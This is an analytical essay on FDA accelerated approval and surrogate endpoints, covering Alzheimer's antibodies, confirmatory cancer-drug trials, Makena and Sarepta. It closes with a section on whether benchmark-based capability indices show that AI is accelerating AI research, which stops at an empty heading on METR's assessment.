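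But the table also shows that plaque removal alone is weak evidence that a drug will benefit patients. Gantenerumab removed about as much amyloid as lecanemab, but neither gantenerumab trial found a significant benefit. The six trials also cover a fairly narrow range of plaque removal, which makes it hard to estimate how much a drug must remove before patients benefit.

At a National Academies meeting covered by Citeline's *Aduhelm Shows Need For More FDA Transparency On Approval Decisions, Surrogate Endpoints*, FDA leaders said they expected the lecanemab results to support their view of the surrogate. The results partly support it by making it more likely that aducanumab had some real effect, since EMERGE now looks less like an isolated success. They don't confirm that effect, because each antibody binds to amyloid differently and has its own side effects. They also don't show that the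 FDA had enough evidence in June 2021, when both successful trials were still unfinished.

### Whether patients would notice

A statistically significant difference on the CDR-SB may still be too small to matter. RxFiles (2022) cites a proposed minimum of 1 point for a clinically important difference. The difference was about 0.4 points for high-dose aducanumab in EMERGE, 0.45 for lecanemab and 0.7 for donanemab.

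This standard may be too strict for trials in early disease. The placebo group in EMERGE worsened by less than 2 points in 18 months, so a drug would have had to prevent more than half of the decline to meet it. The effect is also easier to judge as a delay. If patients decline at a steady rate, slowing the decline by 22% for 18 months delays it by about four months. Lecanemab slowed decline by 27%, a delay of about five months.

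Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on whether the gap keeps widening with treatment. If it does, the benefit could become substantial, but 18-month trials can't establish this. If the gap stays the same, patients gain a few months but need regular infusions and repeated brain scans, and risk brain swelling or bleeding. In the two aducanumab trials, scans showed swelling or bleeding in 41% of patients on the drug, compared with 10% on placebo. About three-quarters of these cases caused no symptoms, and few were serious.

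The Alzheimer's Association, a patient group that campaigned for aducanumab's approval, argued that even a modest delay in decline would matter to families. One specialist told Alzforum that the average effect in EMERGE was too small for patients or relatives to detect. Both could be right, because a person may value a few more months of managing their own affairs even if they can't tell that they would have been slightly worse without the drug.

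### The 2026 pooled analysis

Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, published in April 2026, is the largest recent pooled analysis, covering 17 trials with 20,342 participants. It concluded that after 18 months the drugs had a trivial effect on thinking and dementia severity and at best a small effect on daily functioning. About 119 in 1,000 people on the antibodies had brain swelling, compared with 12 in 1,000 on placebo. The drugs did not increase deaths.

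HealthDay's *Amyloid-Beta-Targeted mAbs Have Little Impact in MCI, Mild Alzheimer Disease Dementia* reports an average effect of 0.12 standard deviations on the CDR-SB. With the standard deviation Biogen assumed when planning EMERGE, that is about 0.23 points, roughly half the effect of lecanemab.

Many Alzheimer's researchers objected that the average combined very different drugs. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) noted that 15 of the 17 trials tested antibodies that had failed or that companies had withdrawn. Some of the early antibodies removed little or no plaque. Including them is reasonable for judging how well this class of drugs has worked overall, but the average is a poor guide to what a patient can expect from lecanemab or donanemab.

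Cochrane also concluded that removing amyloid did not seem to bring clinically meaningful improvement. The pooled average can't support that conclusion by itself, because it mixes drugs that removed a lot of plaque with drugs that removed almost none. The failed drugs do help test whether the trials with the largest reductions in plaque also had the largest clinical benefits. The six trials in the table above suggest that they did, but also that even removing most of a patient's plaque reduces decline by less than a point over 18 months.

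## What confirmatory trials have found, and how they are enforced

Biogen stopped selling aducanumab before its confirmatory trial could show whether the drug worked, but most companies eventually finish theirs. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers 166 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 (61%) to regular approval, 30 (18%) had ended in withdrawal, and 34 (20%) were unresolved. Conversion took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal 3.8 years.

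The 61% conversion rate is based on the FDA's decisions. A company can satisfy the agency without showing that patients live longer or feel better, so the rate doesn't measure how many drugs helped patients.

### Running a trial of a drug that is already on sale

The company designs and runs the confirmatory trial. It discusses the endpoint with the FDA, but agency officials regard the design as the company's responsibility, according to the review *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026).

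A confirmatory trial can also use a surrogate endpoint. A typical cancer drug wins accelerated approval because it shrinks tumours in a trial without a control group. The company then runs a randomised trial, and the FDA may accept longer progression-free survival as confirmation. This is better evidence because the trial has a comparison group. But progression-free survival predicts overall survival only moderately well in many cancers, so the main uncertainty, whether the drug extends life, can remain after the trial succeeds. Ariadna Tibau Martorell, who has studied delays in confirmatory trials, said in Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) that most of these trials still depend on surrogates, many of them unvalidated. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate Endpoints in FDA Accelerated Approvals* describes the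 same reliance outside cancer.

Recruitment usually gets harder once the drug is on sale. Patients who can get the drug by prescription have less reason to join a randomised trial, where they may be assigned to the control group. Some companies respond by recruiting people at an earlier stage of the disease, who have other reasons to join, or by recruiting in countries where the drug isn't available. Both approaches make the trial less informative about the patients already taking the drug.

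Pralatrexate (Folotyn), a lymphoma drug, is an extreme example. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2009, before any confirmatory trial was under way. Doctors began using it as standard treatment, which made it increasingly hard to enrol patients in a trial. Its maker also failed to settle on a dose for combining it with other drugs, and then sold the drug to another firm. The FDA and that firm have agreed on a new trial, due to finish in 2030, 21 years after the approval.

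Companies earn money during such delays. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had missed their original completion dates. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, had spent more than $18 billion on drugs with late trials between 2018 and 2021. Much of that money may have bought effective treatment. Kaltenboeck and colleagues also cite a narrower estimate that Medicare spent $224 million between 2017 and 2019 on ten cancer drugs for uses that later lost approval.

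A company that thinks its drug works has reason to finish the confirmatory trial quickly, because a good result secures the approval and may persuade more insurers to pay. But if the company has doubts, it can gain from delay, since it keeps selling the drug in the meantime. Insurers interviewed for the review suspected some companies of delaying trials for this reason, and the companies replied that the vast majority act in good faith. Late trials tend to involve drugs that had shown less benefit, or more safety problems, when the FDA approved them. This fits the insurers' suspicion but doesn't prove intent, because doctors and patients may also be less keen to join trials of such drugs.

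### How 43% can become 63%

In a study published in JAMA in April 2024, Ian Liu, Edward Cliff and Aaron Kesselheim, of Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, looked at what the trials had shown about patients. Kesselheim is one of the advisers who resigned over aducanumab. The American Association for Cancer Research summarised the study in *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024).

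They found 129 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs between 2013 and mid-2023, counting each use of a drug separately. For 46 of these, granted between 2013 and 2017, the company had had more than five years to complete a confirmatory trial. Liu and colleagues counted a clinical benefit if the trial showed longer overall survival or better quality of life. After a median of 6.3 years, 20 of the 46 (43%) had shown one, but the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval. Hayes (2024), in *Study*, gives the breakdown:

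| Regulatory outcome | Benefit shown | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Regular approval | Longer survival and better quality of life | 7 |
| Regular approval | Longer survival only | 7 |
| Regular approval | Better quality of life only | 6 |
| Regular approval | Neither | 9 |
| Withdrawal | Neither | 10 |
| No decision yet | Trial still running | 7 |

Of the drugs, 43% showed a benefit and 63% received regular approval. Those with regular approval included every drug that showed a benefit and nine that hadn't.

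The other 57% of the drugs did not necessarily fail. Seven trials were still running, and without them the share with a benefit is 20 of 39, or 51%. The nine converted drugs may also help patients in ways their trials were too small or too short to detect. But Liu and colleagues counted any statistically significant improvement, however small, and acknowledge that some may not matter much to patients. Only 14 of the 46 approvals (30%) had led to evidence of longer survival.

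The researchers then examined the evidence behind all 48 conversions of approvals granted during the whole period, including those with less than five years of follow-up. The FDA relied on overall survival in 40% of them and on progression-free survival in 44%. In another 15% it relied on the share of patients whose tumours shrank, usually along with how long the shrinkage lasted. It made the one remaining conversion despite a negative trial. More than half of the conversions therefore relied on surrogate endpoints, as the original approvals had.

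Tumour shrinkage, the weakest kind of confirmation, has also become a more common basis for converting accelerated approval to regular approval. According to Hayes, none of 28 conversions between 2013 and 2020 relied on it, but seven of 19 did between 2021 and 2023. In these cases, the only new evidence may have been more patients or longer follow-up on the measurement that had supported the accelerated approval.

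A recent example is selpercatinib, a drug for tumours with a rare genetic change called a RET fusion. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2022 for such tumours anywhere in the body, and converted this to full approval on July 14, 2026. Pharmacy Times (2026) reports that the evidence came from 75 patients in LIBRETTO-001, a trial without a control group. These patients had many different cancers, so a randomised trial large enough to measure survival might never have finished. That makes the conversion easy to defend, but it also means the FDA stopped asking for proof that the drug helps patients live longer.

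There are also good reasons to use progression-free survival in more common cancers. When patients in the control group switch to the new drug after progression, this can hide a real survival benefit, as it did with oxaliplatin. Cliff proposes using survival as the endpoint for cancers that kill quickly, and carefully measuring quality of life for slower ones, where later treatments affect how long patients live. This seems right, and it removes much of the excuse for the nine conversions, because companies can still ask patients how they feel before progression, even if those patients switch drugs afterward.

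Even a successful confirmatory trial may not show whether a drug helps the patients it was first approved for. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* reports that the approved use changed in 62% of conversions to regular approval, most often to patients at an earlier stage of treatment. A drug first approved for patients with no other options may therefore receive regular approval for people who have just begun treatment, and nobody may ever test it properly in the first group. Cliff adds that the FDA loses much of its leverage at conversion, because it is then harder to make a company finish further trials or to remove the drug.

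### What patients gained from early access

The case for accelerated approval is that some of these drugs work extremely well, and that patients would have died waiting for proof. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, tried to measure the benefit. They estimated that 178,708 Medicare patients received cancer drugs for 90 uses that had accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020, before the FDA converted or withdrew the approval. They used each drug's effect on survival in its trials to model how much longer these patients lived than they would have on the older treatment.

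The total gain was 76,164 years of life, or about five months per patient. Three approvals accounted for 68% of it: nivolumab for melanoma, and pembrolizumab and pemetrexed for lung cancer. Only 45% of patients received a drug for a use in which it had extended survival, and 17% received one for a use that later lost its approval. Medicare's extra spending was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. The cost per year gained ranged from about $26,000 in melanoma to $4.5 million in breast cancer.

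The estimate depends on generous assumptions. When a prescription could have been for several uses, Naci and colleagues assigned it to one in which the drug extended survival. If a drug had been tested only in trials without a control group, they assumed that patients had no other treatment. Other choices lowered the estimate, because they gave no credit for better quality of life and left out everyone under 65. The total could be wrong by a good deal, but the gains were probably concentrated in a few drugs, since those drugs had large effects and many users.

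This pattern supports accelerated approval more than the 43% figure suggests. Approving ten drugs early, of which five do nothing and one adds years of life, may be a good decision, but only if somebody finds out reasonably soon how well each one works.

Other evidence for the pathway is weaker. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared patients in ordinary care and found better outcomes with most of the drugs studied than with existing treatments. The lead authors work for Genentech, which sells cancer drugs. The patients also weren't randomised, so doctors may have given the new drugs to people who were already likely to do better.

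Withdrawals have become faster, though by less than the published averages imply. Among the approvals Liu and colleagues studied, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years for those granted in 2013 to 3.6 years for those granted in 2017. Part of this fall is unavoidable arithmetic. The study ended in 2023, so an approval from 2017 could not have had a ten-year delay, and any drug from that year still awaiting withdrawal wasn't in the average. The same problem affects the finding of Jenei, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval*, that the median time to conversion fell from 4.3 to 2.3 years over a longer period. (Liu and colleagues found that conversions had become slower, from 1.6 to 3.6 years.)

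The number of withdrawals is better evidence. Six accelerated approvals for cancer were withdrawn between 1999 and 2021, and 25 have been withdrawn since. Companies usually gave up these approvals voluntarily after the FDA asked them to.

### Bevacizumab and Makena

Companies have formally contested a withdrawal only three times. The first case involved bevacizumab (Avastin), which blocks the growth of blood vessels that feed tumours. In 2008 the FDA granted it accelerated approval for breast cancer that had spread. Adding it to the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel had extended median progression-free survival from just under six months to more than 11 months, but hadn't significantly extended overall survival.

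None of four later trials showed longer survival with bevacizumab, though in some it delayed progression, but only by about one to three months. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count all four as failing to confirm a benefit, which is a little harsh given that delay. More patients also died from side effects of treatment, which may have cancelled out some of the benefit. In late 2010 the FDA announced that it would withdraw the approval. Genentech, the manufacturer, appealed, and the FDA completed the withdrawal 11 months later, after public hearings. Many of the people interviewed for the 2026 review said the pathway worked in this case because the FDA made a reasonable bet, had trial results within three years, and acted on them.

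Makena, an injected hormone for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby, took much longer. The FDA approved it in 2011 because it reduced births before 37 weeks, which the agency considered reasonably likely to mean healthier babies. In the original trial, 36% of women on the drug gave birth that early, compared with 55% on placebo.

The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, enrolled 1,708 women. About three-quarters of them were outside the United States, in countries where fewer doctors were already prescribing the drug. The results came out in 2019. Births before 35 weeks were almost equally common with the drug (11.0%) and placebo (11.5%), and so were serious complications in the babies (5.6% and 5.0%).

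Makena failed differently from torcetrapib and the heart drugs in CAST, which changed their surrogates as intended. In PROLONG, the larger trial, Makena had no detectable effect on early birth itself, so the trial provides very little evidence about whether delaying birth would have helped the babies. The more likely explanations for the failure are that the first trial's result was partly due to chance, or that the drug works only in women at higher risk, as its defenders argued. The placebo group in the first trial had an unusually high rate of early birth.

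The FDA proposed withdrawal in 2020, and the manufacturer contested it. The process took 30 months and ended in April 2023, 12 years after the approval and about four years after PROLONG. Women kept receiving weekly injections for much of that time.

### Sarepta's drugs for muscular dystrophy

Bevacizumab and Makena both left the market for the uses in question after their trials failed. The outcome has so far been different for Sarepta Therapeutics' drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that mostly affects boys and gradually destroys their muscles. Patients make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells. Three of Sarepta's drugs cause cells to skip a faulty part of the gene and make a shortened form of dystrophin.

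The surrogate was the amount of dystrophin in muscle. This choice has a reasonable biological basis, because people with Becker muscular dystrophy, a milder disease, make shortened dystrophin at roughly 10–50% of the normal level. Key FDA staff thought a drug would have to raise dystrophin to at least 10% of normal to be reasonably likely to help. In trials of Sarepta's first drug, eteplirsen (Exondys 51), the level stayed below 1%, and patients did no better on a six-minute walking test. The FDA approved it in 2016 despite sharp internal disagreement. Sarepta then missed the deadline for confirmatory results and has kept selling the drug.

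A person could accept dystrophin as a surrogate and still doubt that eteplirsen worked. The staff's 10% figure was in effect an informal threshold for the surrogate, and the drug reached less than a tenth of it.

The FDA approved two similar drugs, golodirsen (Vyondys 53) in 2019 and casimersen (Amondys 45) in 2021. The confirmatory trial for both, ESSENCE, compared them with placebo in 225 boys aged 6 to 13. It lasted nearly nine years, and Sarepta (2025) told families that enrolment took most of that time. The main outcome was how fast the boys could climb four steps after 96 weeks. According to Fierce Pharma's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs*, the company switched to this measure from the six-minute walk less than a year before the results.

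In November 2025 Sarepta announced that boys on the drugs had done better by 0.05 steps per second. The trial failed because the P value was 0.309, which means that if the drugs did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 31% of the time.

Sarepta blamed the COVID-19 pandemic, during which many boys missed doses. When it left out 57 participants whose treatment overlapped with the pandemic, the difference rose to 0.11 steps per second, with a P value of 0.09. In March 2026 Sarepta presented a new analysis that left out only 23 participants. BriefGlance's *Sarepta Seeks Traditional FDA Approval for DMD Therapies Amid Conflicting Trial Data* reports a difference of 0.12 steps per second with a P value of 0.050, at the usual limit for statistical significance.

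The pandemic is a fair explanation for a weaker result, since boys who miss doses can't get the full benefit. But Sarepta chose whom to exclude after seeing the data, and then changed its choice. A company that can try several reasonable exclusions will often find one that gives a better P value. If a drug does nothing, ten independent analyses have a 40% chance of producing at least one result below 0.05. Analyses of the same boys aren't independent, so the true risk is lower, but nobody can calculate it without knowing every analysis the company tried. Biogen's case for aducanumab also relied on a subset of patients picked after a failed trial.

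Doug Ingram, Sarepta's chief executive, told investors there was no real risk of losing the approvals. He reasoned that the FDA had required withdrawal only when "no relevant analysis" found sufficient evidence of a benefit. If it did apply that standard, a confirmatory trial could almost never fail, because some analysis will nearly always look favourable.

The FDA has not endorsed that view, but on June 30, 2026, it accepted Sarepta's applications to convert both drugs to traditional approval, and it aims to decide by February 28, 2027, according to PPMD's *FDA Accepts sNDAs to Review Traditional Approval* (2026). Acceptance means only that the applications are complete enough to review. In its June announcement, Sarepta acknowledged that ESSENCE had missed its main goal and pointed to favourable trends, other analyses and years of experience with patients. Both drugs remain on sale during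 the review. If the FDA refuses the applications, it could remove the drugs from the market, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta Plans FDA Run for Duchenne Exon Skippers Despite Confirmatory Trial Failure*.

Ingram has some reason for confidence. Sarepta also sells Elevidys, a $3.2 million gene therapy that gives muscle cells instructions for making a shortened dystrophin. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2023 for young children who could still walk. In the confirmatory trial, EMBARK, children on Elevidys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement, compared with 1.9 on placebo, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some secondary measures, such as the time to stand up, looked better, and patient groups argued that these mattered to families. The FDA converted the approval to a traditional one and extended accelerated approval to patients who could no longer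 walk.

Two patients in that second group had died of acute liver failure by June 2025. The following month the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments, then about a week later let it resume shipments for patients who can walk. Sales fell from $282 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $131.5 million in the third. In November the company said it was working with the agency to remove patients who can't walk from the label. Evidence of harm often arrives before evidence of benefit, as it did here, because a few deaths can reveal a danger, while detecting a modest benefit takes a large trial.

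### The 2022 reform and FDA policy in 2026

The dispute over aducanumab led Congress to change the law in late 2022. Under the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, the FDA can require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report on the trial's progress every 180 days instead of once a year. The act also created a faster procedure for withdrawing approval and a council within the FDA to oversee the pathway.

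The FDA first used the faster procedure on melphalan flufenamide (Pepaxto), a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. The company contested the decision, but the agency completed the withdrawal in February 2024, seven months after proposing it. This was much faster than with Makena but only somewhat faster than with bevacizumab. The procedure shortens only the period after the FDA decides to seek withdrawal. Companies may still take years to produce a result, and the procedure doesn't affect cases like Sarepta's, where the agency hasn't proposed a withdrawal.

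The rule about starting trials early could therefore matter more. Under guidance issued since the reform, the FDA will consider a trial under way if enrolment has begun, the planned completion date is realistic, and the company can show progress towards it. For cancer drugs, the agency now prefers a randomised trial from the outset. The same trial can provide the surrogate results for accelerated approval and, with longer follow-up, the evidence for conversion. This avoids most of the recruitment problem, because the patients have already joined when the drug goes on sale. Labels must also describe the remaining uncertainty about the drug's benefit.

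Exceptions to the rule that a confirmatory trial must start before approval are supposed to be rare, but the case for them is often strongest in diseases with the weakest evidence. Fewer than 150 people in the United States are known to have Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that weakens the heart and muscles. The FDA twice turned away applications for a treatment, elamipretide (Forzinity), and then suggested that the company seek accelerated approval based on patients' knee muscle strength. It granted that approval in September 2025, although enrolment in the confirmatory trial was not due to begin until early 2026. The company had planned to pay for the trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval, which another firm could use to get a faster review. If the rule were strict, a company in that position could be unable to run the trial or bring the drug to market.

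In January 2025 the inspector general reviewed how the FDA had handled 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three of them: aducanumab, Makena and eteplirsen. The agency's process appears to have been sound in most cases, but all three of these drugs stayed on sale for years without a confirmed benefit.

As of late 2026, the written rules are stricter than they were when the FDA approved aducanumab, but it isn't clear how strictly the agency will apply them. BioPharma Dive's *5 FDA decisions to watch in the third quarter of 2026* (2026) described that quarter's decisions as a test of how flexible the agency would be under new leadership. Penn LDI's *The Unfinished Business of Reforming the FDA’s Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026) announced an October expert panel whose agenda still included the rigour and completion of confirmatory trials.

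When a confirmatory trial fails, the FDA has no set process for checking whether a flawed surrogate was the reason, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues. The drug may not have worked, the trial may have been badly designed, or the surrogate may have predicted a benefit that wasn't there. Much of the data that could distinguish these explanations belongs to the company, and the agency often can't share it. Another company can then use the same surrogate without anyone having learned much from the failure.

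### Approvals with no duty to confirm

These rules apply only to accelerated approval. A July 2026 JAMA study by Shkabari and colleagues examined 385 approvals of cancer drugs for adults between 2006 and 2025. According to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, most were regular approvals that expanded the use of an existing drug based on a surrogate, such as to another type of cancer, an earlier stage of the disease or a new combination of drugs. Regular approval does not automatically require the company to show later that patients in the new group live longer or feel better.

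Earlier figures show the same pattern. The ASCO Post's *Characteristics of Data Supporting FDA Initial Approval and Subsequent Indications* describes an analysis of 374 approved uses of cancer drugs. The FDA had used accelerated approval for 45% of first uses but only 23% of later ones. In a recent annual count by the FDA's cancer centre, 37 of 38 new uses of existing drugs received regular approval, compared with 9 of 17 new drugs.

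Treating later uses of a drug differently has some justification. Doctors already know the drug's side effects, and if it extends survival in advanced cancer, it is more likely to help at an earlier stage too. Some of the surrogates are also well supported, such as disease-free survival for anti-HER2 drugs in early breast cancer. But Kim and Prasad found strong support for few of the surrogates behind regular approvals. A benefit in one group of patients also doesn't guarantee a benefit in another, especially in early disease, where surgery has already cured many people and further treatment can only harm them.

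Critics have mostly asked the FDA to grant accelerated approval less often, but this would leave patients less protected if the drugs instead received regular approval on the same surrogate. The researchers are concerned that the agency uses accelerated approval too little, according to the RAPS headline. The FDA can still ask for more evidence after a regular approval in individual cases, as it did with duvelisib.

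The number of studies supporting new drugs in general has also steadily declined, according to *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026), which reviewed every novel drug the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024. Since 2017 the most common number has been one. This alone doesn't show that standards have fallen, because a single well-run trial that measures survival can be stronger evidence than two that measure tumour shrinkage. But a single study can't be checked against a second result, and the case for aducanumab was shown to be weak when two identical trials disagreed.

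## How benchmark scores become a claim that AI research is accelerating

The claim that AI is speeding up AI research resembles the case for aducanumab. Both rest on the inference that because a measurement has improved, something harder to observe has probably improved too. The most thorough version of the claim is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, judged that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. This is research acceleration, an increase in the rate of AI progress caused by AI doing or assisting AI research. Most of the public evidence for research acceleration is benchmark scores, which only record how many tasks a model got right. Getting from the scores to the claim takes five steps.

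1. Testers run each AI model on many benchmarks.
2. A statistical method turns the results into a capability index, which is one score per model.
3. Analysts plot the index against time and fit a line. Its slope is the rate of progress.
4. They divide the recent slope by an earlier one. A ratio of 2 means progress has doubled in speed.
5. They estimate how much of the increase is due to AI and how much to other causes, such as extra staff or computing power.

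### The threshold at a factor of two

A doubling in the pace of AI progress matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which overall capabilities improve, relative to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating the work, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

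In that definition, "overall capabilities" covers more than any set of benchmarks. "Fastest sustained rate" is a demanding baseline because a company can't cross the threshold by comparing itself with a slow year. Under "observes or expects", Anthropic can cross the threshold based on a forecast, as it did in November 2026.

### From task results to one index

No single benchmark can track progress for long, because models eventually get nearly everything right, leaving better ones no room to score higher. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were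 getting harder to measure.

To compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, researchers therefore have to join easy benchmarks to hard ones. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. Epoch uses item response theory, a method from human testing in which the ability of the people and the difficulty of the questions are estimated together. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the formula:

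score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The discrimination, α_b, sets how sharply scores on the benchmark rise as capability increases. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. When α is 1, the curve gives these scores:

| Capability minus difficulty | Score |
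|---|---|
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |

Epoch knows only the scores, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations that fit them best.

Suppose three models, P, Q and R, come out a year apart. On an easy benchmark with an α of 1, P scores 27% and Q scores 50%, so Q is one unit more capable than P. On a harder benchmark, Q scores 27% and R scores 73%. If α is also 1 there, R is two units ahead of Q and progress has doubled in speed. If α is 2, R is only one unit ahead and progress hasn't sped up.

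The scores of Q and R can't show which α is right, but P's score on the harder benchmark can. The formula predicts that P will score about 12% if α is 1 and about 5% if α is 2. With 100 questions, whether we conclude that progress doubled or stayed steady depends on seven answers from P, the oldest and weakest model.

Real indices draw on much more data than this, but the data is still limited. According to Lewis, the ECI covers about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and a typical model has scores on only a minority of the benchmarks. By comparison, a test for people may have hundreds of questions, each tried by thousands of people.

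### What one unit of capability means

Lewis argues that nobody has a scale for AI capability on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement. The order of the models is fairly reliable, since a model that scores higher on many benchmarks is probably better. But showing that progress is accelerating means comparing the sizes of two gains, which requires equal units.

Changing the scale's zero point or the size of its unit doesn't affect the ratio of the slopes. Epoch once gave the model GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and, after changing the scale, a score of 150. Such a change multiplies every slope by the same number, which cancels out of the ratio. Stretching one part of the scale more than another can distort the ratio.

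One such choice is the S-shaped curve. The step from 50% to 88% counts as twice as large as the step from 27% to 50% only because of this convention, and Lewis says other curves can fit the scores just as well. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem because models' ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with their rank order, so a different curve would change the overall picture little.

That correlation is less reassuring for a ratio of slopes. A quantity that grows steadily from 0 to 1 also has a correlation of 0.97 with its own square, yet the square grows three times as much in the second half of the period as in the first. Two versions of an index could therefore give models almost perfectly correlated scores even if only one version showed progress accelerating.

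Lewis is more worried that benchmarks change as the models do. People design new benchmarks to tell the current best models apart, so the tasks track what those models are becoming good at. The ECI began rising faster in mid-2024, around when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Many new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time. The new benchmarks' average discrimination is about 1.5 times that of the older ones, which fits Lewis's suspicion that the index had come to favour the new models' strengths.

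Epoch's method can distinguish improvements in models from changes in benchmarks only by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, it can only rank the models.

Lewis calls the evidence for a tilt in 2024 far from conclusive. A distortion of this kind could hide an acceleration as easily as create a false one, so the critique doesn't show that progress has been steady. But it does mean that an estimate such as 1.9 needs checking under other assumptions about the scale, and METR's own checks gave a wide range.

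### A measurement that ranks the models differently

Pretraining loss is another measure of progress. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures since GPT-3.5. He suggested that AI companies set common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

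Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with the company's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan added that a company can shift its loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test, and that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

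The size of the gap is clear from four OpenAI models in Kaplan's data:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss of the four models, but it came third on the AECI, 12 points behind o3. Three of Anthropic's own models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss as each other but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI.

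The AECI is the better guide to what these models can do, because users get the model after both stages of training. But reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and most benchmarks are made up of such tasks. An index can therefore reflect a real improvement that loss does not, and still exaggerate how widely it applies. Kaplan favours combining several measurements, including one of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

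Kaplan's charts also include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A trend fitted only to public models omits the most recent points.

### Epoch's test for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch tested whether capabilities had accelerated at all. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four measurements: the ECI, an index of maths benchmarks, an index from a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, and METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. (Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, which otherwise grows exponentially.)

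The researchers tested eight curves on each measurement, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. They fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated. This is a stricter test than finding which curve best fits all the data, because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly.

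Progress had accelerated on three of the four measurements. A pair of straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine the exact growth rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change.

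Lewis thinks the agreement between the other measurements is weaker evidence than it looks. The time horizon combines short, simple tasks with longer ones that probably discriminate more sharply between models, and its trend steepens near the point where models move from one set to the other. If so, it has the same flaw as the ECI and can't independently confirm the ECI's result. WeirdML is a single benchmark with lower discrimination, so Lewis's account also explains why scores on it didn't accelerate.

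Epoch's explanation is plausible, but it would be stronger if progress had also sped up with reasoning models outside maths and programming, where the three accelerating measurements are concentrated. Either way, a new training method was enough to explain the 2024 acceleration without AI-driven research, so a steeper slope alone isn't enough to identify its cause.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

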